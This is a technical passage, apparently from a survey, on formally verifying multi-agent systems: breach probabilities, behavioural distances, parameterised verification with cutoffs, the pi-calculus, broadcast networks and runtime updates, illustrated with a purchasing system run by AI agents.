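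Agents that run on the same model probably do not fail independently. In the 63% example, the expected number of breaches is one whether or not failures are independent. If failures cluster, the chance of any breach is lower, but a breach is more likely to involve many agents at once.

In the purchasing system, this risk comes from the trusted part and not from the requesters, since the proof holds whatever they do. A single approver that handles a million requests, with a 10⁻⁶ probability of wrongly registering an order each time, also has a 63% chance of at least one breach. This is a good reason to have ordinary code register the orders.

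### Behavioural distances

Probabilistic bisimilarity requires matching states to move to equivalent states with exactly the same probabilities, so an agent that breaks a rule once in a million steps is not equivalent to one that never does. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) describes a behavioural distance, which instead assigns each pair of states a value between 0 and 1 that measures how differently they behave, with 0 for bisimilar states.

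One such distance relaxes the definition of bisimulation by a tolerance ε. Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, calls a symmetric relation R an ε-bisimulation if, whenever it relates s to t, the following holds for every action a and every set of states X:

```
Pr(s does a and reaches X) ≤ Pr(t does a and reaches R(X)) + ε
```

Here R(X) is the set of states that R relates to some state in X. The ε-distance between two states is the infimum of the tolerances for which such a relation exists.

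The Kantorovich distance, which researchers have studied more, can differ greatly from the ε-distance. It measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into another. Desharnais compares a perfect channel with one that fails with probability ε at each use. The ε-distance between the channels is ε, but their Kantorovich distance is 1, the maximum, even when ε is as small as 10⁻⁶. This is because the imperfect channel survives n uses with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

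The ε-distance bounds the error in each step, while the Kantorovich distance accounts for all future steps. A small ε-distance alone is weak assurance for a payment system that runs for years, because small errors in each step can add up.

Distances also have a counterpart to congruence. If a new agent is close to the old one, the system with the new agent should be close to the system with the old one. Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, work out how close for the common operators, using a Kantorovich distance. If two components run in parallel and their replacements are at distances d₁ and d₂ from them, both below 1, the distance between the old and new systems is at most

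```
1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)
```

For n agents, each at distance d from its specification, applying this bound repeatedly gives 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, the same form as the breach calculation. Setting d to an agent's chance of a breach within 100 steps, about 10⁻⁴, again gives 63% for 10,000 agents. Conversely, to keep 10,000 agents within 1% of the specification, the company needs each agent to stay within about 10⁻⁶ over the whole period. Gebler and colleagues use their bounds both ways on a network protocol, deriving guarantees for the whole from assumptions about the parts, and requirements on the parts from a requirement on the whole.

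Replication is harder. Gebler and colleagues prove that the distance between `!P` and `!Q` can exceed the distance between P and Q, but only by a bounded factor. This bound is possible only if differences count for less the later they appear. Without such discounting, unlimited copies of a slightly faulty agent can bring the distance up to 1. But discounting suits payments badly, since an unapproved payment costs the company as much in the thousandth step as in the first. A fixed time limit is easier to justify, though the company must renew the assurance when the limit expires.

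All these calculations need a breach probability, which in practice is an estimate. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) develops assume-guarantee rules, including a circular one, for systems whose probabilities are uncertain.

Small differences also accumulate over successive versions of an agent. If version 2 is within ε₁ of version 1, and version 3 is within ε₂ of version 2, then version 3 is guaranteed only to be within ε₁ + ε₂ of version 1. An agent that changes every week, and stays within 0.001 of the previous week's version, could after a year be 0.052 away from the originally verified version. Each new version therefore needs to be compared with the specification as well as with the previous version.

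## Populations of unknown size and changing connections

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, which verification researchers call state explosion. Twenty agents with five states each have 5²⁰ joint states, about 9.5 × 10¹³. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this growth on robots that move along separate tracks. Two robots gave 201 states, 30 gave about 1.3 × 10²⁷, and 60 gave about 3.6 × 10⁵⁷. Their model checker needed 18 seconds for 30 robots and more than 14 minutes for 60. With 90 robots, it had not finished building the model after an hour.

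The proof about approved payments avoided this problem because it didn't model the requesters' internal behaviour. A rule about the requesters themselves, such as "no agent orders twice in one day", does need such a model, and the company may not know how many requesters there will be. Parameterised verification aims to prove such a rule for every number of agents at once.

### Counting agents

Counter abstraction, already used for interchangeable requesters, keeps one counter per state to record how many agents are in that state. Twenty identical agents with five states each then have only 10,626 configurations, the number of ways to write 20 as an ordered sum of five counts. The abstraction works only if the property being checked does not single out any agent.

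If the number of agents is unknown, the counters have no upper limit and the graph is infinite again. One remedy is to count only "none", "one" and "many". Five states then give at most 3⁵ = 243 combinations, however large the population. This abstraction loses some information. Suppose the approver has issued exactly two approvals, so that "many" agents hold one. When one of them uses its approval, the count could become "one" or stay "many", and the abstraction must allow both. It therefore allows three or more payments from two approvals, which can't happen in the real system. If the abstraction contains no violation, the real system contains none either, but a violation in the abstraction may be a false alarm.

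No method can avoid such compromises in every case. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that parameterised verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system. In a standard argument, each of n agents holds one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and together they simulate the machine until it halts or runs out of tape. Some population reaches the halting state if and only if the machine halts, because a halting run uses finitely many cells. A model checker can search the state graph for any single n, but an algorithm that covered all n would decide whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

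### Cutoffs

For some classes of systems, checking a small population is enough. A cutoff is a number c such that if a property holds for c agents, it also holds for every larger number of agents.

Verifying a system with a few agents does not show that it is correct with more, unless there is a known cutoff, a population size such that a system correct up to that size is correct at every size. Suppose each requester places one order, the company's account holds enough money for two orders, and no agent checks the balance. A model checker finds no fault with one or two requesters, but three can overdraw the account.

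Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved a cutoff for systems built from copies of one template agent. The template has asynchronous actions, which an agent performs alone, and synchronous actions, which all agents perform together once all are ready. Properties refer to agents through variables, as in "for every two agents i and j". The cutoff is the number of variables, which is two in this example.

The proof compares a system of two agents with a system of n:

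- Any run of the large system gives a run of the small one. Deleting the steps that the other agents take alone leaves i and j doing exactly what they did before.
- Any run of the small system extends to the large one. Each extra agent copies the first agent, repeating its solo steps straight after it, and so is ready for a synchronous action whenever the first agent is.

In both cases, i and j pass through the same states, apart from pauses while other agents move. The logic has no operator for "in the next step", so the pauses do not affect whether a formula is true. With such an operator, formulas could be used to count the agents, and the problem would become undecidable again.

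In the robot example, each robot starts at position 0 and has a sensor that may be off by one. It halts when the sensor shows 3 or more, and should stop in the goal region, between positions 2 and 4. The property "Every robot that enters the goal region stays there" has one variable, so checking a single robot settles it for any number. The property "Whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region" has two variables. A robot "knows" a statement if the statement is true in every reachable situation that looks the same to that robot. Checking two robots settled this second property for any number in less than 0.1 seconds, whereas checking 90 robots directly had been infeasible.

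The limitation is that agents can influence each other only through actions that all of them take together, which excludes a requester that writes to one particular approver. Later work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio relaxed the conditions. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* covers a more expressive class. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016) allows agents with different roles, such as approver and requester, and gives cutoff procedures for three ways agents may interact. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2017) adds variables with unlimited ranges, such as prices. Since the general problem is undecidable, a company has to check that its system belongs to one of these classes before it can use the corresponding method.

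In all these models, the number of agents is arbitrary but stays the same throughout a run. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) lets agents join and leave at any moment. Verification is then undecidable, even if only finitely many agents ever take part in a run. The proof uses the number of agents in a certain state as the value of a counter, which drops whenever one of those agents leaves. The result is a lossy counter machine, some of whose long-run behaviour no algorithm can predict. The paper identifies one class of open systems for which verification is decidable. For another class, it gives a partial procedure that may fail to return an answer.

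### Agents with neural networks

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and use ordinary code to list the actions each perception allows.

Their method keeps a separate model only of the agents that the property mentions. One abstract agent, called the zero-one agent, stands for all the others. Its state records, for each possible agent state, whether at least one of them occupies it. This is enough because each agent observes only which actions occurred in a round, not who performed them or how many agents did. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the abstract system can do everything that any larger real population can. They also prove that, for any limit on the number of steps, some real population can do everything that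 the abstract system can within that limit. A property that must hold in all runs up to a fixed length therefore holds for every population exactly when it holds in the abstract system and in the smallest real one.

They tested the method on a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. In each round, an agent loses 2 points if it guards and gains 1 if it rests, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. A small neural network decides from an agent's health whether it volunteers to guard. The network has two hidden layers of four neurons and was trained with four agents that all shared it.

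The question was whether at least two agents could be alive after a given number of rounds. Two agents can both survive two rounds but not three. In the first round one agent guards, which leaves it with 1 point and the other with 4. The other guards next, which leaves both with 2. An agent that guards in the third round drops to 0 and dies, and if neither guards, both die. With three agents, the model checker found runs in which at least two survive for three, four and five rounds. Survival is not guaranteed in every run even for one round, because all the agents may choose to rest.

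Checking was slow even though the network in this experiment is tiny. For three named agents in the abstract system, checking five rounds took 37 minutes, and checking six exceeded the one-hour limit. The method covers only a bounded number of steps because the unbounded problem is undecidable for such agents. It also assumes that every agent runs the same network, trained beforehand.

Language-model agents also have memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers systems of several neural agents that remember earlier inputs, provided that a finite set of piecewise-linear constraints can describe the whole system. Many small networks meet this condition, but large language models generally do not because their attention layers use functions that are not piecewise linear.

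### Identical agents that learn different things

Two copies of an agent may be identical when the company deploys them and different a month later. Counting then saves much less, because the model needs separate counters for each type of agent. For 20 agents with five states each, the figures are:

| Types of agent | Agents of each type | Joint states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,626 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,002,001 |
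| 4 | 5 | 252,047,376 |
| 10 | 2 | 576,650,390,625 |
| 20 | 1 | 95,367,431,640,625 |

The cutoff proof fails when agents learn to behave differently from one another, because it relies on every extra agent being able to copy the first. The rule "No agent orders twice in one day" has one variable, so checking one agent is enough if all agents are identical. If one agent in a hundred has learned to order twice, the population breaks the rule even though the template still passes the check.

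Agents that differ only in what they remember can still be copies of one template if the template includes the memory. But ten bits of memory turn 5 states into 5,120, and 20 identical agents then have about 6.5 × 10⁵⁵ configurations, even when only the number of agents in each state is tracked. A language model's notes contain far more than ten bits, so the template has to keep only the few facts that affect the property being verified, such as whether the agent has ordered today.

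If the agents fall into a few known types, the model can include each type. Kouvaros and colleagues note that their results on open systems extend to any finite number of different behaviours. Alternatively, a single template can let each agent choose freely among all the behaviours that any agent might learn. De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso point out in *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) that such a uniform description is always possible in principle, but becomes hard to understand and maintain when the robots differ greatly.

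A permissive template also satisfies fewer properties. If it allows agents to order twice, the rule about ordering once does not hold, and something else, such as a limit in the payment service, has to enforce it. The most permissive template is the arbitrary process E in the proof about approved payments. Behaviour that no template covers raises the problem of updating running agents, which the next section discusses.

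### Connections in the pi-calculus

Many formal verification methods, including the cutoff theorem for robots, assume fixed connections, which is a common objection to formal verification. The pi-calculus allows connections to change. In the purchasing system, for example, every approval creates a new link.

This flexibility makes automatic checking harder. The full pi-calculus is Turing-complete, so its terms can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every term whether it will reach a bad state. Automatic tools therefore work on restricted fragments.

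In the finite-control fragment, processes may loop forever and exchange names, but cannot create further parallel processes as they run. Links can change, while the number of processes cannot grow. The approver and the payment service use replication, so they would have to change:

```
A = ask(x,o).(νk) x̅⟨k⟩.r̅e̅g̅⟨k,o⟩.A
S = reg(k,o).k().p̅a̅y̅⟨o⟩.S
```

Both now handle only one purchase at a time, which makes the term easier to check but the system it describes worse. If a requester receives an approval and then vanishes, S waits forever for that requester's signal and no other order gets paid. The company could run several copies of S, but each vanished requester would still block one of them.

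The depth-bounded fragment allows the number of processes to grow. It limits how deeply private names must be nested when the term is written as economically as possible. The purchasing system with its original requesters belongs to this fragment, because every state has this form:

```
(ν reg,pay)( A | S | B | (νx)(νk)( ... ) | (νx′)(νk′)( ... ) | ... )
```

Any number of purchases can exist side by side, but the nesting never exceeds four names: `reg`, `pay`, one `x` and one `k`. For depth-bounded terms, an algorithm can decide whether a process in a given bad state can ever appear.

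Delegation can take a system out of this fragment. Suppose an agent passes part of its task to a new agent over a new private channel and waits for the answer, and each new agent does the same. The chain of private channels can then grow without limit. A rule limiting delegation to, say, five levels would keep the depth bounded, even if each agent could have any number of helpers.

### Broadcasts to unknown neighbours

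Links between deployed agents can also change for reasons unrelated to any message, such as a network fault or a new firewall rule. Delzanno, Sangnier and Zavattaro's *Parameterized Verification of Ad Hoc Networks* (2010) studies this kind of change in a model of wireless devices. The model also fits software agents that send each message to everyone on a contact list, as long as contacts are mutual.

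Every agent in the model runs the same finite-state protocol. An agent can take an internal step, broadcast a message or receive one. The agents form a graph, and a broadcast immediately reaches all the sender's neighbours. Neighbours whose current state has no rule for the message ignore it. The initial graph may have any number of agents, linked in any way.

Here is a small protocol of this kind, with `!` for broadcasting and `?` for receiving:

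```
start   --!approve-->  start
start   --!freeze-->   frozen
start   --?freeze-->   stopped
frozen  --?approve-->  error
```

Any agent can approve orders or declare a spending freeze. When an agent declares a freeze, its neighbours should stop approving orders. The agent enters `error` if it later hears a neighbour approve one.

Delzanno and colleagues ask three questions about such protocols:

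- COVER: can some network reach a situation in which at least one agent is in a given state, such as `error`?
- TARGET: can some network reach a situation in which all agents are in states from a given set? If these are states in which agents are stuck, this asks whether the whole network can get stuck.
- REPEAT-COVER: does some network have an infinite run in which a given state keeps occurring?

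For the freeze protocol with fixed links, the answer to COVER is no. When an agent declares a freeze, all its neighbours that are still in `start` move to `stopped`. Only agents in `start` can approve, and no rule returns an agent to `start`, so the declaring agent never receives another approval. This argument holds for graphs of any size, but it is specific to this protocol. Delzanno and colleagues prove that all three problems are undecidable when the links are fixed but unknown, so no algorithm can replace such arguments in general.

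### Why fixed connections are harder

The undecidability proof shows that agents can use a fixed network as a computer. They must first find out how they are connected, using a three-message handshake. An agent of type A broadcasts `req`, an agent of type B answers with `ack`, and A replies with `ok`. An agent that hears one of these messages at the wrong point drops out permanently. For instance, B drops out if it hears two requests before answering, since it then has two neighbours of type A. If B completes the handshake, exactly one of its neighbours is an A that has also completed it, and every other neighbour of the two has dropped out, so the pair can communicate without interference.

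A longer version of the handshake links agents into two lists that start at a common control agent. Three kinds of agent alternate along each list, so each agent can tell its predecessor from its successor.

The agents then simulate a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 if the counter is above zero and otherwise jumps to another instruction. Each counter is a list of agents marked "zero" or "nonzero", and its value is the number of nonzero agents. To add 1, the control agent sends a message down the list to the first zero agent, which changes its mark and sends back a confirmation. To test for zero, the control agent checks only the first agent's mark.

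The lists must be long enough for the largest values the counters reach. COVER is the question of whether any network works, so if the machine halts, some network is large enough. An algorithm for COVER would therefore decide whether a Minsky machine halts, which is impossible. Small additions to the protocol extend the result to TARGET and REPEAT-COVER.

If links can change arbitrarily between broadcasts, agents can no longer rely on the lists they have built, and all three problems become decidable. Each broadcast can reach any subset of the agents able to receive it, so only the number of agents in each state matters, not the graph.

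This makes the system a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each protocol state becomes a place, and each agent becomes a token. To simulate a broadcast, the net moves the sender's token to a temporary place, does the same for any number of possible receivers, and then moves the tokens to their new states. Any tokens left in a temporary place represent agents that have permanently lost contact with the rest of the network. Algorithms already existed for the corresponding Petri net problems, so the translation solves all three problems.

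COVER turned out to be easy. Delzanno, Sangnier and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Parameterized Reachability in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, showed that with arbitrary rewiring it takes only polynomial time. Their algorithm keeps a set of states that some agent can reach, beginning with the initial states. It repeatedly adds the following:

1. every state that an agent can enter by broadcasting from a state in the set;
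2. every state that an agent can enter from a state in the set by receiving a message that another agent in the set could broadcast.

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, so it needs no more rounds than there are protocol states. It doesn't need to count agents, because if one agent can reach a state, any number can. A larger network can run many separate copies of the same history and connect them afterwards.

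For the freeze protocol, the set begins with `start`. The first round adds `frozen` and `stopped`. The second adds `error`, because an agent in `frozen` can receive an approval from an agent in `start`. Two agents are enough to reach `error`. One declares a freeze while they have no link, a link then forms, and the other approves an order.

The difficulty depends on the question. Deciding whether the system can reach a situation in which certain states are present and others absent is NP-complete, and deciding whether it can reach one with exact numbers of agents in each state is PSPACE-complete.

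*Reconfiguration and Message Losses in Parameterized Broadcast Networks* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar, 2019) also gives a cutoff. If a protocol with q states can reach a bad state under arbitrary rewiring, then some group of at most 2q agents can reach it in at most 2q² steps. The freeze protocol has four states, so the limits are 8 agents and 32 steps. Some protocols need numbers of agents and steps that grow at these rates, so no bound of a lower order is possible.

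### Networks with a known shape

Many agent networks have a structure that is at least partly known and does not change constantly. An organisation may know, for example, that all its requesters communicate only with a few central services. Delzanno and colleagues therefore also studied fixed networks in which every path that visits no agent twice has at most K links. A central service with any number of clients meets this condition with K = 2.

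Long lists cannot exist in such networks, and COVER becomes decidable. The algorithm works backwards from the bad state, collecting the smallest networks that can lead to it. A theorem about graphs with bounded paths guarantees that this search ends. This decidability result resembles the one for the depth-bounded pi-calculus, which also excludes long chains.

TARGET is still undecidable if paths may have three links. The proof uses a star, with a control agent in the middle and the counters' units around it. The control agent can't check directly that a counter is zero, but it can guess that it is and then broadcast a message that moves any remaining unit to a special state. A wrong guess therefore puts at least one agent in that state. The condition in TARGET can require that no agent end up there, which the condition in COVER can't express.

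| Connections | COVER | TARGET | REPEAT-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Fixed, with simple paths of at most K links (K ≥ 3) | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Changing arbitrarily | decidable in polynomial time | decidable | decidable |

*Parameterized Verification of Safety Properties in Ad Hoc Network Protocols* (Delzanno, Sangnier and Zavattaro, 2011) reports that COVER is undecidable even when any two agents are at most two links apart. COVER is decidable if every agent has a link to every other, but the worst-case running time grows too fast for practical use.

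### Lost messages and crashed agents

Bertrand and colleagues also proved that fixed networks in which a broadcast sometimes fails and reaches nobody have exactly the same reachable states as networks that rewire arbitrarily. In the freeze protocol, losing the `freeze` message has the same effect as the missing link, because the neighbour keeps approving orders. "No agent reaches `error`" is therefore true only if the links are fixed and the messages are reliable.

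According to *Verification of Ad Hoc Networks with Node and Communication Failures*, COVER is decidable if messages may get lost or agents may be temporarily out of contact, but undecidable if agents may crash or restart, or if they can detect that two messages have collided. Intuitively, the agents that survive a crash can still use their reliable links to compute, whereas random message loss makes links unreliable.

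A company usually wants to know that its system is safe, and it can use the polynomial-time algorithm for this despite the undecidability result, even if its agents crash and restart. The algorithm considers every run that can occur, along with some that cannot. Fixed links are covered as links that happen never to change. A crashed agent behaves like one that has lost all its links forever, and a restart behaves like an agent losing its links and an unused agent taking its place. Agents that leave or join can be treated the same way. If the algorithm finds that `error` is unreachable under arbitrary rewiring, then `error` is unreachable in all these cases. The algorithm may wrongly answer "reachable", and undecidability means that no algorithm can always be right about both answers.

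### What arbitrary rewiring gives up

This approach can raise false alarms. For example, the algorithm reports an error in the freeze protocol even though the protocol is safe on a fixed, reliable network. The alarm is correct, however, if agents can join after a freeze, because a newcomer that doesn't know about the freeze may approve an order, which is the reported fault. The company could fix this by having every approver ask a central service whether a freeze is in force, but the system's safety would then depend on the link to that service.

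Arbitrary rewiring also rules out guarantees about the connections themselves. "Every requester has exactly one approver" and "the sales agents cannot contact the bank" are both false if any link can appear at any time. Guarantees of progress fail as well, since every agent might lose its links forever. Proving that each request gets an answer requires an assumption about the network, such as that a broken link to the approver always comes back and stays up long enough for a reply.

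The purchasing system needs both assumptions. The links among requesters may change in any way, but if the private links on `reg` and `pay` could change too, any requester could register its own order. The pi-calculus can express this difference through restriction, but the broadcast model can't, since all its agents follow the same protocol and have no private channels. In practice, it's often enough to protect a few critical links and assume nothing about the rest.

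### Addressing agents by their attributes

In large, changing populations, an agent may not know the names of suitable partners. De Nicola and colleagues observe that robots in a swarm often don't know each other's identities, and that choosing partners by their current task or abilities can be more useful. One of the languages they review, SCEL, is a process calculus with this feature. Its components expose attributes, and a message goes to whichever components currently have the right ones. A requester could address its order like this, in simplified notation:

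```
send ⟨x,o⟩ to any agent with role = approver and limit ≥ price(o)
```

Nobody has to update the requester when approvers join, leave or get a new spending limit. Groups form and dissolve as attributes change.

ReCiPe, a formalism by Yehia Abd Alrahman and Nir Piterman, supports model checking of systems with similar communication. Its agents can connect to and disconnect from channels during a run, and senders can set conditions on the receivers' attributes. A broadcast goes to any agent that is ready, while a multicast waits until the connected agents can take part. The model checker R-CHECK tests temporal properties of such systems by translating them for an existing symbolic checker. An R-CHECK model lists its agents individually, so the number of agents is fixed even though their connections can change. State explosion also remains a problem.

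These languages make changing connections easier to describe, but the proofs still depend on the attributes being correct. If agents can declare their own attributes, an impostor can set its role to "approver" and receive orders. As with a false address in a registry, the payment service would still block the payment. The system would lose that protection if the service instead accepted registrations from any agent with the role "approver", unless something outside the agents' control assigned the roles.

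## Updates to the behaviour of running agents

A company may want to install a new version of an agent while the old one is partway through a purchase. The pi-calculus has no operator for this. It can describe an agent that changes at a point its designer chose, such as the approver that behaves as M1 until a signal arrives on `strict` and as M2 afterwards. But a separate copy of P1 handles each request that M1 has accepted, and the signal on `strict` does not stop those copies.

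Passing channel names may not be enough to model updates to a running agent's behaviour. *Session Types with Runtime Adaptation* (Di Giusto and Pérez, 2013) argues that replacing, suspending or restarting a process affects the whole process and has to happen in one step, whereas a message that carries a name changes only one link. This does not prove that name passing is insufficient, because the pi-calculus can simulate any program and so can imitate these updates in some way. However, a proof about the imitation would have to cover the mechanism for stopping processes as well as the agents.

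### A calculus with an update operator

Bravetti, Di Giusto and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptable Processes*, build updates into the calculus itself. They start from CCS without private names, so processes exchange only bare signals, and add locations and updates:

```
a[P]       P runs at the location a, where an update can reach it
ã{U}.Q     apply the update U to whatever runs at a, then go on as Q
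•          a hole in U, to be filled with the current state of that process
```

In `a[P]`, the process P runs at location `a` and communicates with the rest of the system as if the brackets were not there. When an update for `a` interacts with `a[P]`, a single step replaces `a[P]` with the update's context U and puts P in every hole in U. The location also disappears unless U contains it.

A requester at location r asks for approval, waits for a yes, and uses the approval. The approver is `A = !ask().y̅e̅s̅`. The update adds a process that writes a log entry.

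```
        r[ a̅s̅k̅.yes().u̅s̅e̅ ]      | A        | r̃{ r[ • | l̅o̅g̅ ] }
 ask →  r[ yes().u̅s̅e̅ ]          | A | y̅e̅s̅  | r̃{ r[ • | l̅o̅g̅ ] }
 r   →  r[ yes().u̅s̅e̅ | l̅o̅g̅ ]    | A | y̅e̅s̅
 yes →  r[ u̅s̅e̅ | l̅o̅g̅ ]          | A
```

The update happens between the request and the answer, but the requester keeps its place in the purchase because the hole carries its state over. An update without a hole, such as `r̃{ r[ a̅s̅k̅.yes().l̅o̅g̅.u̅s̅e̅ ] }`, would discard that state. The new requester would ask again, and the approver would issue two approvals for one order, leaving one for any process that listens on `yes`.

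### Recovering from errors

An update may be the cure for a fault, so Bravetti and colleagues ask whether a system recovers. They mark faults with a signal e and call a state an error state if some process in it is ready to send e. They then define two properties:

- Bounded adaptation, for a given number k: no run passes through more than k error states in a row.
- Eventual adaptation: no run stays in error states for ever.

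The formal definition of bounded adaptation forbids k error states in a row rather than k + 1, but this does not affect the results below. Bounded adaptation is a safety property, and eventual adaptation is a liveness property.

Both properties must hold however often updates occur. The company supplies an initial system P and a finite set M of processes that may apply updates to it. Bravetti and colleagues define a cluster as P together with any number of copies of each process in M, and they require each property to hold for every cluster.

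A system that stops for good in an error state satisfies eventual adaptation, because its run of errors is not infinite, so the company has to check for deadlocks separately. Neither definition includes the assumption that a waiting update is eventually applied. If one agent signals an error while two others can exchange messages forever, both properties fail because there is a run in which only those two act. This holds even if a real scheduler would soon apply the repair.

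### Which updates can be checked

Whether an algorithm can decide these properties depends on where the holes in an update may stand. Bravetti and colleagues compare three update patterns:

- Unrestricted updates may have holes anywhere, even behind a prefix. `r̃{ resume().r[ • ] }` suspends the requester in its current state until a signal arrives on `resume`.
- Unguarded updates may not have a hole behind a prefix, so whatever survives the update keeps running without a pause. They may have no hole, which replaces or deletes the agent, or several, which copy it, as in `r̃{ r[ • ] | r[ • ] }`.
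- Preserving updates have exactly one hole, and no prefix in front of it. The agent continues as before, and the update can only add something beside it or move it to another location.

The results also depend on whether updates can create and destroy locations. Bravetti and colleagues call the topology dynamic if updates can do this and static if they cannot. Topology here means how locations are nested, not who can communicate with whom.

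| Updates | Topology | Bounded adaptation | Eventual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | dynamic | undecidable | undecidable |
| Unrestricted | static | undecidable | undecidable |
| Unguarded | dynamic | decidable | undecidable |
| Unguarded | static | decidable | undecidable |
| Preserving | dynamic | decidable | undecidable |
| Preserving | static | decidable | decidable |

Unrestricted updates make both properties undecidable because they can build a Minsky machine, the two-counter computer that also appears in the proofs about fixed networks. The location `r[ u̅.u̅.z̅ ]` stores the number 2 as a chain of two signals u followed by z for zero. The update `r̃{ r[ u̅.• ] }` adds 1 by putting the chain behind another u. To subtract 1, the program receives a u. The chain offers only one signal at a time, so the program can receive z only when the counter is zero. When the machine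 halts, the program can keep signalling an error indefinitely. An algorithm for either property would therefore decide whether the machine halts. Without updates, this version of CCS is no more powerful than a Petri net.

Unguarded updates cannot put a running process behind a new prefix, so every sequential piece of a reachable state already appears in the original text. States differ only in how many copies of each piece they contain and how their locations are nested. Bravetti and colleagues represent each state as a tree and call one state smaller than another if its tree fits inside the other's. A larger state can do everything a smaller one can. Kruskal's tree theorem implies that every infinite sequence of such trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one. Transition systems with these two properties are called well-structured, and a backward search on them always terminates.

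The search starts from the smallest error states and finds the smallest error states that can lead to them in one step. It repeats this until it finds error runs of the forbidden length, then finds all the smallest states that can lead to such a run. Bounded adaptation fails if some cluster is at least as large as one of these states. Kruskal's theorem is necessary because nesting has no limit. For example, the update `r̃{ r[ r[ • ] ] }` adds a level each time it occurs.

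Eventual adaptation remains undecidable for unguarded updates, although they can encode only an unreliable Minsky machine. The number 2 is now `r[ u̅ | u̅ | z̅ ]`, where z is always available, so the program may wrongly treat the counter as zero. When it does, it resets the location with an update, which deletes the remaining copies of u. Each addition uses up a token from a finite stock and only a subtraction returns it, so every such mistake permanently shrinks the stock.

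The program restarts the simulated machine each time it halts, and signals an error throughout. It can keep restarting the machine for ever only if the simulation eventually stops making mistakes, in which case at least one simulation is correct from start to finish. The program therefore has an infinite run of errors exactly when the machine halts. This argument does not apply to bounded adaptation, because a finite run can be full of simulation mistakes, so we cannot infer from it whether the machine halts.

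With preserving updates and a static topology, updates never remove anything from its location, and no new locations appear. A state is then a count of the copies of each piece in each location, which makes the system a Petri net. Bravetti and colleagues add a place to the net that gains a token at each step of an unbroken run of errors. Eventual adaptation fails exactly when the number of tokens in that place is unbounded, and a known algorithm can decide whether it is. If preserving updates can also create locations, it is again possible to build an unreliable Minsky machine, though the construction is harder because updates can no longer delete processes.

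Ordinary maintenance can fall inside or outside the decidable class. Bravetti and colleagues model a cloud application that copies itself when demand rises and deletes copies when demand falls. This takes only unguarded updates, so an algorithm can check whether every request for more capacity disappears within k steps. If the operator can also suspend the scaling policy and resume it later, the model needs a guarded hole and is no longer in the decidable class. A particular system outside the class may still have a proof, but no algorithm can find one in every case.

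*Towards Dynamic Updates in Service Composition* (Bravetti, 2015) reports that the results for bounded adaptation extend to a small temporal logic. The company could use this logic to check that a fault does not return after a repair. Bravetti also notes that adding private names would make these calculi Turing-complete. The purchasing system relies on private names for its approvals and for `reg` and `pay`, so none of these algorithms applies to it directly. The company could check a simplified model with fixed signals, but would lose the guarantee that nobody else can send on `pay`.

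### Updating a conversation between agents

Replacing one agent is risky if the new version expects different messages. Suppose the approver's new version asks for a cost centre, the code of the department that will pay, before deciding. If the requester switches to its matching version first, it waits for that question while the old approver tries to send a decision, and both are stuck.

A choreography avoids this by describing the whole conversation in one program, from which a compiler derives each participant's part. An exchange such as "the requester sends an order to the approver" is a single instruction, so the programmer cannot write a send without the matching receive. Dalla Preda, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Choreographies*, extend this idea to programs that change while they run. The programmer marks the replaceable parts as scopes. In their notation, slightly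 simplified, an approval could look like this:

```
request: Requester(order) → Approver(o);
scope @Approver {
    decision@Approver = decide(o);
    answer: Approver(decision) → Requester(d)
}
```

The update that adds the cost centre is another piece of choreography, which replaces the body of the scope:

```
question: Approver(null) → Requester(_);
code@Requester = lookUp();
reply: Requester(code) → Approver(c);
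decision@Approver = decide(o, c);
answer: Approver(decision) → Requester(d)
```

The name after `scope @` identifies a coordinator, here the approver. When the conversation reaches the scope, the coordinator either selects an update and sends each participant its part of the new code, or tells everyone to keep the old code. It then waits until all of them have finished the scope. Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that the resulting programs have no deadlocks or races, meaning messages that arrive in an unexpected order, and that this remains true after any update that meets three conditions:

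- The update involves only participants that already take part in the scope.
- The update is connected, which roughly means that each participant has enough information to act in the right order. "The requester writes to the approver, then the bank writes to the auditor" is not connected, because the bank cannot tell when the first message has arrived.
- The update's messages carry fresh labels, so that no participant confuses them with messages from the original program.

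The proof also requires every local computation to return a value. A call to a language model can be such a computation, like `decide` in the example, provided the surrounding code returns an error value when the model fails to answer. Retraining the model then leaves the choreography unchanged.

Nobody has to know the updates when the program starts, and the set of available updates can change at any moment without the participants being told. However, the participants must run whatever code the coordinator sends them. That may be acceptable within one company, but requesters from other companies have little reason to agree to it. A population with a coordinator for each conversation is also only partly decentralised.

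Deadlock-freedom is also a limited guarantee. An update that replaces `decide(o)` with a fixed yes meets all three conditions, and so does one that removes the approver from a scope that handles payments.

### Replacing one participant at a time

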